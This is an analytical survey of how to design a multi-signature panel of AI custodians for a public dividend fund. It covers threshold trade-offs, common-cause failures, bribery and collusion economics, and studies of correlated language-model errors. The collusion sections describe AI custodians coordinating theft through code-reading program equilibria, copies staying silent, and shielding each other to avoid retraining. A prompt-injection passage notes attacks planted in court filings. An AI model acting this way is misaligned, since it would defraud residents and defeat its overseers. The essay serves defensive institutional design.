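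*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, a 2025 summary of research on shared wallets, models the same trade-off. Let τ be the threshold as a fraction of all the keys. The owner can reach it with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and a thief with probability 1 − bτ²/2, where a is larger if keys are easier to lose and b is larger if they are harder to steal. In this model, the owner loses everything if too few keys remain, and half on average if both sides can sign. The best threshold is then τ = √((b − a)/(ab)), which rises when keys become harder to steal or harder to lose. With a = 1 and b = 2, the formula gives 0.71, almost exactly five of seven. But the thief then has an even chance of reaching the threshold, so the formula is a better guide to whether the threshold should rise or fall than to its exact value.

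The wallet study assumes that the owner's chance of access is independent of the thief's. When a reader objected, the researchers agreed that strictly speaking the two are not independent. For a dividend panel they could be closely linked, since a state that seizes three custodians takes their signatures away from the residents and may gain them for itself.

The study also suggests changing the threshold over time. Because owners gradually lose keys, it is often best to start with a high threshold and lower it after set delays. A panel could require five signatures on the payment date, four if the payment has not gone out ten days later, and three after twenty. This would rescue many stalled payments, but it would also let an attacker who controls three custodians gain the power to pay by causing a delay. In one version of the model, a thief learns more each time the keys are used, and if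 the thief learns fast enough, the threshold should rise instead. A monthly dividend uses its keys for as long as it exists, so a panel's designers would need to know which version applied to them.

### Different thresholds for different acts

The panel can use different thresholds for different actions. Suppose any three of the seven custodians can release a fixed payment to a fixed list of recipients, while six must agree to change the rules. Blocking the payment then takes 7 − 3 + 1 = 5 custodians, and blocking a rule change takes 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. The panel would need two keys, one requiring three shares and the other six, and the paying bank would accept the first only for these payments and the second only for rule changes.

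On the earlier assumptions, a shortage of available custodians would block payments only 0.0006 percent of the time, compared with 0.38 percent under the single threshold of five. A corrupt rule change would require six custodians, which has a yearly chance of one in ten million if they fail independently. A shortage would block rule changes 4.4 percent of the time, but this does little harm because a rule change can usually wait a week. The arrangement suits a dividend well because urgent actions need fewer custodians than dangerous ones.

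The new risk is that three corrupt custodians can now release money. Three or more are corrupt in 0.38 percent of years, which gives a 31 percent chance of it happening at least once in a century, even without any shared cause. If the payment were fixed, they could do little harm, because the money would still go to the right people in the right amounts, though they might send it early or twice. Two groups of three need not have a member in common, so if the network were cut, honest custodians on each side could also release the June payment. Much of the protection would therefore come from the bank, which would have to hold the list of recipients, the amount and the date, and reject any second order for the same month.

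The list cannot stay fixed, however, because people are born, move and die. If changing it takes six signatures, any two custodians can keep newborn children off it by refusing to sign, but if it takes only three, any three can remove everyone in a province. A designer could require three signatures to add a resident and six to remove one, but then three corrupt custodians could add a million fictitious people. A safer rule might let three custodians add a resident only with a certificate from a civil registry that the panel does not control, although someone could then capture the registry as well.

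People could also disagree about which acts belong in which class. Raising the payment in line with prices could count as routine or as a rule change, and whoever decides which it is has some of the power that the two thresholds were meant to separate. The mandate would have to list the routine acts in advance and treat everything else as a rule change.

The most serious problem is that two custodians can now block a necessary cut. Suppose the $1 trillion fund pays a fixed $50 billion a year and loses half its value in a crash. If it then earns 5 percent a year, the payments will use up the remaining $500 billion in about fourteen years. Three custodians can keep the payments going until then, and two can veto any reduction. If replacing a custodian counts as a rule change, two can also veto the replacement of a faulty one, even when they are the faulty ones. A formula that links the payment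 to the fund's value would make the vote on a cut unnecessary here, but no formula will cover every case.

### Whether anyone can show that failures are independent

In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. A 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged the engines, which restarted only after the aircraft descended below the cloud. Downer, who tells the story, argues that engineers and regulators assume failures are independent more often than they demonstrate it. If five custodians failed together, their overseers might dismiss the warning signs, as the pilots had been trained to do.

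Identical backups can fail together because they share the same design flaws. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because each had produced a number too large for it to handle, and the rocket broke up. The usual remedy is to have separate teams design the backups differently. Experiments show that this makes a system safer than identical backups would, but less safe than the independence formula predicts. Designers with similar training who work from the same specification tend to arrive at similar designs. They also share an idea of what is normal, so unusual conditions are difficult for all their designs at once. Seven companies building custodians to one mandate would have the same problem whenever something happened that the mandate's drafters had not imagined.

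Engineers can also give the backups different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Custodians could check residence against tax records, civil registries and bank accounts instead of all trusting one database. This would help against a forged registry, though a war or an earthquake could damage several registries at once. Maintenance should also be separated. All three engines of one Lockheed airliner failed because the same staff had serviced them and left out the same seals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same job on each engine. A panel could forbid one contractor to update several custodians, and could space the updates weeks apart so that a bad one is noticed before it reaches five custodians.

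Some parts of a system have no backup. A system with spares needs something to decide which part has failed, and if that device also has spares, something must choose among them. At Kegworth in 1989, 47 people died after the pilots of a twin-engined airliner misjudged which engine had failed and shut down the good one. In the custodian proposal, the deciding part with no backup is the bank's signature check. If the bank's software accepts a forged order, the seven custodians provide no protection, however careful they are.

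Operating experience cannot settle the question quickly either. If a shared cause of failure has a 0.5 percent chance of occurring each year, a panel exposed to it would have a 78 percent chance of running for fifty years without trouble, so fifty good years would be weak evidence of safety. It would take about 600 trouble-free years to show with 95 percent confidence that the true yearly rate was below 0.5 percent. Aviation regulators face a similar problem, and they rely heavily on records from earlier aircraft and insist that new designs closely resemble old ones. AI custodians have no such record, and each replacement of the underlying models would make any record they had built up less relevant.

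### When more guards make things worse

After the attacks of September 2001, experts told the U.S. Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger for three reasons. A new guard may cause a failure that disables all the others, guards may work less hard when they expect colleagues to cover for them, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected.

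Sagan explained the first with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. Each added engine is a backup, but it can also explode and bring down the aircraft. In his example, 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines too. Downer assumes that each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight and that one failure in ten is an explosion. The chance of disaster is then 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used very different probabilities for its 777 but reached the same conclusion and gave the plane two engines.

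A custodian would be like an exploding engine if its corruption could spread, for example through false data that the others trust or software that they download from it. Suppose one corruption in ten spreads to the whole panel. Each custodian then has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of corrupting all the others, and a panel of seven has a 3.4 percent chance of total corruption. With nine custodians the chance is 4.4 percent, and with eleven or more it exceeds the 5 percent chance that a single custodian is corrupted. A larger panel therefore eases the trade-off between theft and stoppage only if the custodians are well isolated from one another.

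*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis* overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. It distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common external cause. This distinction is useful here because the remedies differ. Isolating custodians stops corruption from spreading between them but doesn't fix a flaw they all had from the start. Adding custodians makes spreading more likely but doesn't change the chance of an external cause such as a war.

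Sagan's second reason, shirking, would matter when custodians check an order before signing it. If each one has a 90 percent chance of spotting a forged order, the chance that five or more miss it is about 0.02 percent. If each relies on the others and its chance of spotting the forgery falls to 50 percent, the chance that five or more miss it rises to 23 percent. Whether AI systems would shirk depends on what they are trying to achieve, and economists have formal models of when members of a group do so.

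The size of the effect is disputed even for people. Sagan's illustration gave a lone guard a 75 percent chance of success and took 15 points off every guard's effectiveness for each colleague added, so a force of six was useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each colleague added. The force's chance of success then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right. He also suggested that larger forces might do better because they have enough people to require that nobody handles a critical task alone, and because a single traitor does less harm among twenty guards than among five. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan 2008) simulated a security force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but such a simulation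 works out the consequences of its assumptions without testing them. Sagan later said, in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the exchange with Bunn had shown how little good empirical work existed.

There is at least one well-documented case of overconfidence in a backup. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, four managers at the company that made its booster rockets wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal stood behind the first, but the cold had stiffened both seals. A legislature with a seven-member panel might reason the same way and drop its audits, its emergency cash reserve or the right of residents to sue.

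Bunn also pointed out that attackers do not choose targets at random but look for a weakness that the designers missed. This applies to every calculation above. Nuclear regulators therefore specify an attack that a site must be able to defeat, and then send mock attackers to try it. A panel's designers could do the same and require, for instance, that payments continue even if two host states are hostile and one maker is compromised at the same time. A panel of seven custodians with a threshold of five would fail this test if each of the three adversaries controlled a different custodian, because only four would be left to approve payments. Meeting the requirement would take either a larger panel or a lower threshold for payments.

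### Copies, error correction and very long periods

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most ambitious claim for redundancy in AI institutions. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. If that were right, a dividend mandate could outlast any government.

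The first part of their argument concerns storage. Computers hold information as discrete digits, so they can keep many copies and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each of seven copies of a digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in ten million, and the error rate falls exponentially as copies are added. Repeating each step of a computation on several machines protects processing in the same way. This repetition increases a computation of w steps to a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is practical even for very long computations. If copies are kept in many places, some would survive any local disaster.

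Even a perfectly stored AI system may change its goals as it learns about the world. *AGI and Lock-in* offers several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each a different summary of the facts, and let them compare conclusions. Less experienced copies could supervise more experienced ones, and a majority vote could remove changes that are effectively random. The paper considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

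These measures protect against random corruption but not against a flaw in the original. If the first custodian misreads the mandate and excludes residents who are temporarily abroad, every faithful copy will do the same. All seven copies would vote to cut those residents off, and adding thousands more would not change the result. Error correction would preserve the mistake, because it would treat a copy that read the rule correctly as damaged. A reset could also undo a repair by restoring the version from before it. In the formula s + (1 − s) × B, copying can bring B close to zero but does not change s. B was already negligible in the running example, so the century risk would still be 39 percent.

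The argument's own caveats support this point. Its error-correction methods need errors to be independent, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but "can't be assumed for larger scale interference", such as a meteor that hits the whole computer. It also assumes that the builders have given the AI the right goals before the copying starts, and treats that as a separate problem that people could probably solve with enough time. Under that assumption, a shared misreading is a mistake in construction and doesn't refute the claim about stability. But keeping the dividend correct for three hundred years requires a way to find such mistakes after the panel has begun work.

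*AGI and Lock-in* proposes extensive testing, including tools for reading an AI system's internal computations. These could reveal a flaw, but the proposed testers are often copies of the system under test, or closely related systems, and may not recognise an error they would make themselves. Giving the copies different summaries of a case shows whether their judgment depends on the order of the facts, but it does not help if every order leads to the same wrong answer.

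Copying and diversity therefore protect a panel against different failures. Each maker could run many error-corrected copies of its own custodian and reset them often, which would reduce random corruption and keep the custodian available when a data centre fails. All those copies would still count as one custodian with one key share. To catch a flaw in the original, the panel needs systems that other people built differently. But systems that differ enough to notice each other's mistakes will also disagree about some cases where neither is clearly wrong, and may then block a payment.

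## Economic theory: custodians that bargain, shirk or collude

A custodian's chance of going wrong may depend on what there is to gain, though reliability theory treats that chance as fixed. An engine is no more likely to fail because someone would profit from the crash, but an official who controls a trillion dollars attracts larger bribes than one who controls a thousand. Economists treat such officials as having their own aims, mostly in work on regulators of private companies. A custodian's aims could be those of the AI system or of the company that runs it.

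### Why two auditors are harder to bribe than one

Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that splitting oversight among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, in which a regulator serves the company it oversees. In *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont (2000) gave a simple version of the idea that he had worked out with Mathieu Meleu. In this version, a company knows its own costs but the government does not, so a low-cost company can claim high costs and keep the difference. A regulator sometimes finds proof of the low costs and can either report it or sell its silence. To keep the regulator honest, the government must offer a reward at least as large as the bribe.

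A dividend fund would have the same problem with companies it partly owns. Suppose one of them conceals $100 million that it owes the fund. The company would pay up to $100 million for silence, but bribes are awkward to pay and hide, so a $100 million bribe is worth only $50 million to the custodian. The company's accounts and its bank records each have an independent 50% chance of containing proof. A single custodian that checks both finds proof 75% of the time, and the fund must then pay it $50 million to match the bribe. The expected cost of keeping the custodian honest is therefore $37.5 million.

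Now suppose one custodian checks the accounts and another checks the bank records. A custodian that finds proof does not know whether the other has found some too. If the other has, and reports it, the first custodian's silence is worth nothing. The bribe therefore has only an even chance of going through and is worth $25 million on average, so a reward of $25 million is enough. Each custodian earns that reward half the time, so the expected cost for the pair is $25 million. The fund saves $12.5 million, the $50 million bribe times the one-in-four chance that both find proof.

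A flat reward can fail, because two custodians that each expect the other to stay silent would both do better by taking the bribe. Laffont and Meleu instead propose rewarding a custodian only if it reports alone, here with $50 million. The expected cost is still $25 million, but a custodian that expects its colleague to stay silent no longer gains by taking the bribe.

The effect is stronger with more custodians. If seven each had an even chance of finding proof, one that found it would have only a 1-in-64 chance of being the only one, and the $50 million bribe would be worth less than $0.8 million. This works only if a single report is enough to expose the company. If the panel needed five signatures to publish an accusation, the company could suppress it by silencing three custodians. A sensible mandate would therefore let any one custodian publish evidence, even though moving money requires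 five signatures.

In this model, it helps if the custodians see the same facts. If both always found the same proof, neither could sell its silence while the other was reporting, and the cost of keeping them honest would fall to zero. This doesn't contradict the earlier warning from reliability theory, which was about custodians that make the same decisions for the same reasons, because here they share information but still decide separately.

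Laffont also reviews a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that supports assigning each side of a question to a different investigator. An investigator whose reward depends on the final decision has no reason to keep looking after finding evidence for one side, because evidence for the other side could only make it lose the reward. A panel could have one custodian search for residents wrongly left off the rolls and another search for people wrongly included.

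### Deals between the regulators themselves

According to Laffont, the "major weakness" of these arguments is that they assume the separated regulators will not collude with each other. If the two custodians share what they know before approaching the company, they can sell their silence jointly, and the cost of keeping them honest returns to $37.5 million. Laffont and Martimort's result also requires "safe" side deals, meaning offers that the company would accept whatever its true costs. It does not cover a regulator that risks making an offer only some companies would accept.

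Collusion between regulators is rarely perfect, however. A conspirator may not know what its partner has found and may suspect the partner of exaggerating to get a larger cut, which makes a deal harder to reach. A government can take advantage of this by controlling what each regulator sees. For example, a panel could assign its audits at random and keep the assignments secret.

Custodians that inspect one another are a harder case, because each can overlook the other's faults in return for the same favour. Laffont and Meleu (1997), in *Reciprocal Supervision, Collusion and Organizational Design*, studied two agents who supervise each other. They found that giving the agents better information about one another may hurt the organisation, and that the organisation may do better to drop one of the two inspections or bring in a third party. They also found that allowing the collusion may be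 the best policy, since preventing it costs money too. For the panel, this favours outside inspectors over custodians that certify each other's fitness.

Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, found that splitting oversight is worth more in developing countries, but that the reasons for this also make it more expensive to implement. Where bribery is easy, the separated regulators are also more likely to collude with each other. In the example, a 40 percent chance that the two custodians collude would cut the expected saving from $12.5 million to $7.5 million, before subtracting the second custodian's running costs.

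### A test on American shipping

The United States split its shipping bureaucracy in stages. According to the Maritime Administration, Congress abolished the U.S. Maritime Commission in 1950 and divided its work between a regulatory board and an agency that promoted shipping. The Federal Maritime Board's *Annual Report 1960* (1960) describes how one official still headed both. In 1961 the board became an independent commission.

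Marín Uribe and Sicotte (2003), in *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, studied how investors reacted when a reorganisation split one maritime agency's duties between two. If shipping companies had been profiting from a captured regulator and the split made capture harder, news of it should have lowered the companies' value. They found strong evidence that investors thought the split was bad for ocean carriers, and some evidence that industries with net exports benefited.

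The result fits the theory, but it is indirect evidence because it reflects what investors expected. They would also have marked down the carriers if they had expected stricter officials. The two agencies also had different duties, whereas the custodians would all do the same job. The study therefore supports dividing tasks among agencies more than it supports having seven custodians sign the same order.

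### When a government wants to reopen the dividend

A government may sincerely promise a dividend and later want to change the terms, which economists call a commitment problem. In regulation, it arises when a company reveals its true costs in the first years of a contract and both sides then see a bargain they would prefer. A company that expects this will behave differently from the start, for instance by hiding how cheaply it can produce.

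Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled two regulators who deal with the same company, one moving before the other. They reach a less efficient outcome than a single regulator would, and the company earns less from its private information. If the regulators cannot fully commit to a contract, however, this inefficiency brings a benefit in later periods. Renegotiation is harder with two regulators than with one, so the original promise is more credible.

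Suppose a government in a recession wants to halve the dividend for two years. If rule changes require signatures from six custodians, it must win over all six instead of just one. It might offer one custodian's maker a tax concession and another's a contract, and the sixth to agree could hold out for most of what the deal was worth. The difficulty of making a cut protects residents even in years when nobody proposes one, because people who trust the payment can sign a long lease or leave a job without saving in case it is repealed.

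The same protection can also block a justified cut. Suppose each custodian judges independently and would approve a justified cut 80 percent of the time and an unjustified one 30 percent of the time. Compared with relying on a single custodian, requiring six of the seven to approve would lower the chance of an unjustified cut passing from 30 percent to 0.4 percent, but would also lower the chance of a justified one passing from 80 percent to 58 percent. Laffont draws a similar lesson from work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz: requiring several approvals is better when mistakes do serious harm and bad proposals are common, while letting any one official approve is better when most proposals are good. This is another reason to require more signatures for a rule change than for a payment.

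Martimort's model applies only loosely to the panel, because its regulators deal with a company on the public's behalf, while the custodians would restrain the government itself. Laffont adds that having several regulators strengthens a promise only if they do not collude. If the custodians negotiated as a bloc, the government would again need to make only one deal.

### Custodians that leave the work to others

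Scott Sagan's worry that extra guards would each do less assumed that a guard's effort falls by a fixed amount for each added colleague. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003), a political leader decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies instead choose their effort or their policies according to preferences that may conflict with the leader's. Duplication can help when the agencies disagree with the leader, but it helps less if even one agency wants nearly the same thing as the leader. Several agencies may also do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others.

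A simpler calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that checking an order takes a custodian 1 unit of effort, and that missing a forged order does every custodian harm equal to 5 units. A lone custodian always checks. With seven custodians, each would rather save the effort if someone else is going to check. In equilibrium, the chance that the other six all skip the check is one in five, because the expected loss from skipping then equals the 1 unit of effort saved. Each custodian therefore checks about 24 percent of the time, and 15 percent of the orders go unchecked, even though all seven custodians are competent and want the forgeries caught.

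The mandate can prevent this by naming the custodian responsible for each check, so that it is clear who missed a forgery. It could also require planting false orders and recording which custodians notice them.

Ting also found that duplication may be unnecessary if the leader can take a task away from an agency. A government that could dismiss a bad custodian might therefore need only one, but a government hostile to the dividend could dismiss a good one for refusing to stop the payments. The panel proposal uses several custodians, despite the duplication, to avoid giving the government that power.

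### How much a conspiracy would pay

Five custodians that stole the whole $1 trillion fund would gain $200 billion each. Collusion does not pay if

G < q × L,

where G is each conspirator's gain, q is the chance of detection and L is what a detected conspirator loses. L includes the stolen money if the authorities recover it, and any bond that the custodian's maker has deposited as a guarantee of good behaviour. The table shows how large the bond would have to be if there were no other penalty.

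| Chance of detection | Money recovered? | Bond if the whole fund is at risk | Bond if one month's payout is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | $400 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 90% | No | $222 billion | $0.93 billion |
| 50% | Yes | $200 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 90% | Yes | $22 billion | $0.09 billion |

If the money is gone for good, no realistic bond can protect the whole fund. Seven bonds of $222 billion each would total more than the fund. Raising the threshold hardly helps, since seven thieves would still get $143 billion each. Limiting how much money the signatures can release helps far more. If they can release only one month's payout of about $4 billion, five conspirators gain about $0.8 billion each, and a large company could post a bond that outweighs that gain.

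The limit works only if someone notices a theft before the next payment. If theft went undetected for three months, the gain would triple. Some other mechanism must also keep the rest of the fund out of the custodians' reach, and whoever controls that mechanism could become the new target for bribery. Large lawful transfers, such as moving the fund to another bank, would need a separate procedure with a long public delay.

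A smaller gain also makes it easier to reward informers. A $1 billion reward for exposing the plot would exceed a conspirator's $0.8 billion share of one month's payout, but not a $200 billion share of the fund. The first conspirator has to recruit four others, and if each has an independent 30 percent chance of reporting the approach, there is only a 24 percent chance that all four stay silent. Traceable key shares could also help identify a custodian that sold its share.

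None of this stops extortion. Three custodians could refuse to sign until someone paid them a ransom. A ransom equal to one month's payout would give them $1.4 billion each, more than each of five thieves would get by stealing it. The better defence is a default rule that keeps payments going, because refusing to sign would then give the custodians less leverage.

### Custodians that do not want money

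A bond gives a company reason to watch its custodian, but it deters the AI system itself only if the system cares about losing the money or about how its maker would respond. A system that cares about neither has an L of zero, so any gain is enough to make collusion worthwhile for it. Replacement or retraining might be a loss to a system that wants to keep pursuing its current aims. That would deter it from colluding when it expects to be caught, but it would also give it a reason to shield other custodians that might shield it in return.

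The monthly limit on payments may also restrict the wrong thing, because an AI system might care less about cash than about influence over the companies in the fund. The limit would not reduce the voting power of the fund's shares. Giving those votes to a different body would leave the custodians less to gain, whatever they wanted.

A different problem arises if the two auditing custodians are copies of one system and each reasons that the other will adopt the same policy. If both report what they find, a custodian with proof receives $50 million when it alone has proof and nothing otherwise, for an average of $25 million. If both stay silent, it receives $50 million when it alone has proof and $25 million when they share the bribe, for an average of $37.5 million. Silence now pays better, even though the two have exchanged no messages. Removing the temptation costs the fund $37.5 million,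 the same as with a single auditor.

This depends on how the copies reason. A custodian that treats its colleague's decision as fixed would never lose by reporting. Decision theorists disagree about which way of reasoning is rational. Copies would also be easier for a conspirator to recruit. If the four custodians approached all made the same choice, they would all stay silent 70 percent of the time instead of 24 percent.

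### Side deals written in code

Human conspirators find it hard to trust one another because no court will enforce their agreement. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz showed how computer programs could keep an agreement without a court if they can read each other's code. He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

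Suppose two conspiring custodians gain $0.83 billion each if both keep quiet. If only one informs, it earns a $2 billion reward and the other loses a $1 billion bond. If both inform, neither gains or loses anything. Informing is then the better choice whatever the other does, so the plot should collapse. Now let each custodian submit a program that keeps quiet if the other's program is identical and informs otherwise. If both submit this program, both keep quiet. A custodian that submits any other program causes the other to inform, and so gets at most zero instead of $0.83 billion.

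Raising the informer's reward to $200 billion would change nothing, because no custodian could be the only informer. The designer could instead pay each custodian more than $0.83 billion even when both inform. The plot would then fail, but custodians that wanted money could stage plots in order to report them.

Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players. Suitable programs can sustain any outcome of the original game that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others combined to punish it. These outcomes include theft, so distrust between conspirators cannot be relied on to stop them. The theorem does not predict that custodians will collude, since honest cooperation is also among these outcomes. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares such programs with legal contracts, in which each party's promise also depends on the other's. A court would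 refuse to enforce a contract to rob the fund, but the programs would carry out the agreement themselves.

The original program is fragile because a single extra space would make two copies differ. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simple alternative that usually simulates how the other program would respond to it and then does the same. With a small probability it cooperates without simulating anything, so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. They do not need identical code to cooperate, so using custodians from different makers would not rule out this kind of deal.

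Reading another custodian's code helps a custodian collude only if it can be sure that the other is really running that code. Modern AI systems are also hard to predict from their internal numbers, although a custodian with a copy of another could test it on many cases. The panel could guard against collusion by keeping each system's code and trained model secret from the others, by limiting messages between custodians to those needed for signing, and by having the bank enforce the monthly limit even if the custodians collude. But residents have good reason to want the code published, so that they can check what decides their income, and the custodians could then read it too. Showing the code only to outside inspectors would avoid this, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

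## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same errors

Custodians can also fail together without colluding, because they may all make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written computer programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, where independent failures would have produced about 126, and on two inputs eight failed at once. About half of the faults appeared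 in more than one program. Advocates of running several versions side by side attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had warned that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence suggest, but had not called it useless.

### Measuring shared errors

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. Two models that pick at random among three wrong options will choose the same one a third of the time, so a higher rate is a sign of shared error.

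*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) counts the tests that two programs both fail, because programs have no fixed list of wrong answers to compare. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average by chance. Two programs that each fail six of 30 tests should therefore share 1.2. Sharing three would be about two standard deviations above that, close to the average excess the researchers found on ordinary inputs.

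A third method correlates the models' errors across many questions. The result, ρ, is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ).

Eight votes with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found a ρ of 0.53 between models from different families. Seven custodians with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.59, when small models made rough numerical estimates.

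Models can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common except the questions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, credits this idea to Eckhardt and Lee, who modelled software failures on the assumption that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose seven custodians decide separately, without copying one another. One question in ten is hard, and each custodian misjudges half of the hard questions and 1 percent of the easy ones, so each is wrong 5.9 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, five or more would be wrong together on about 14 questions in a million. But five or more are wrong on 23 percent of the hard questions, which is 2.3 percent of all questions, more than 1,600 times as often.

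Because five custodians must back the same order, it also matters whether models that fail on the same question choose the same wrong answer.

### Results from tests, law and code

Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. In the smaller set, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate, while the rate was about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, using a different measure, that mistakes become more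 similar as models improve.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, since two accurate models would both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error* flagged 5.5 percent of the paper's questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them hardly changed the result.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 companies each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the companies had ranked them independently. Part of the difference arose because some companies had picked the same model. Similarly, if one custodian wrongly judges a resident ineligible for the dividend, the other six may be more likely to make the same error than if they judged independently.

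*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a custodian's work. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

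The average model scored only 0.746, so the vote did much better than a typical member and beat 11 of the 15. If the models' errors had been independent, though, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The result shows that using a panel instead of the best model may sacrifice some accuracy, especially if the panel includes weak members just to increase its size. This is no reason to replace the panel with the best model, because that model would again be a single point of capture.

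Nogueira and colleagues tested code, which has the advantage of precise instructions. They had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages and discarded solutions that failed basic checks. A single solution passed all the tests for its problem 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five passed 91 percent of the time. This improvement was 44 percent of the gain possible if errors had been independent. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Even the best pair of models did slightly worse together than the stronger model did alone.

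Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The researchers also read about 650 faulty solutions by hand and found that different failure patterns could share a cause. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the same bad shortcut.

Contrary to Kim and colleagues, the researchers who studied code found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. They think this is because strong models avoid simple errors that weak ones share. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and the code study left out the largest commercial systems. It is therefore unsettled whether the most capable models, which a panel would most want to use, are becoming more alike in their mistakes.

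### When mixed groups did better

The clearest result in favour of diversity comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original instructions to AI coding systems built on 23 models. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entrance test. Across a million inputs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group of three failed on more than 419.

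Much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program, which accounted for more than half of the failures. The shared faults were harder to remove. Of the pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. A panel of custodians should therefore cope well with one badly defective member, but much less well with a fault that several members share.

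*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that committees of different models had error correlation low enough for majority voting to work. Committees made AI judges more resistant to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the text under review. Custodians would face this attack if someone planted one in a court filing or a residence record.

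Models can also fail on the same question in different ways. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI systems on 500 everyday calculations. The systems' errors had correlations between 0.40 and 0.65, but the systems often made different kinds of error. One question asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5 percent interest, compounded weekly. Two systems gave the right answer, $53,892.27, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. If three of the five had to sign for the same amount, they would not approve any of these amounts, including the right one. Ordinary software can do such sums reliably, so a panel need not vote on them.

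### What a developer's name leaves out

According to Ghanem, the fact that seven custodians come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors are independent, because companies train their models on overlapping public text, may start from the same base model or learn from the same larger one, and often tune their systems to pass the same tests. Choosing a different company changes the later stages of training but usually leaves much of the data the same.

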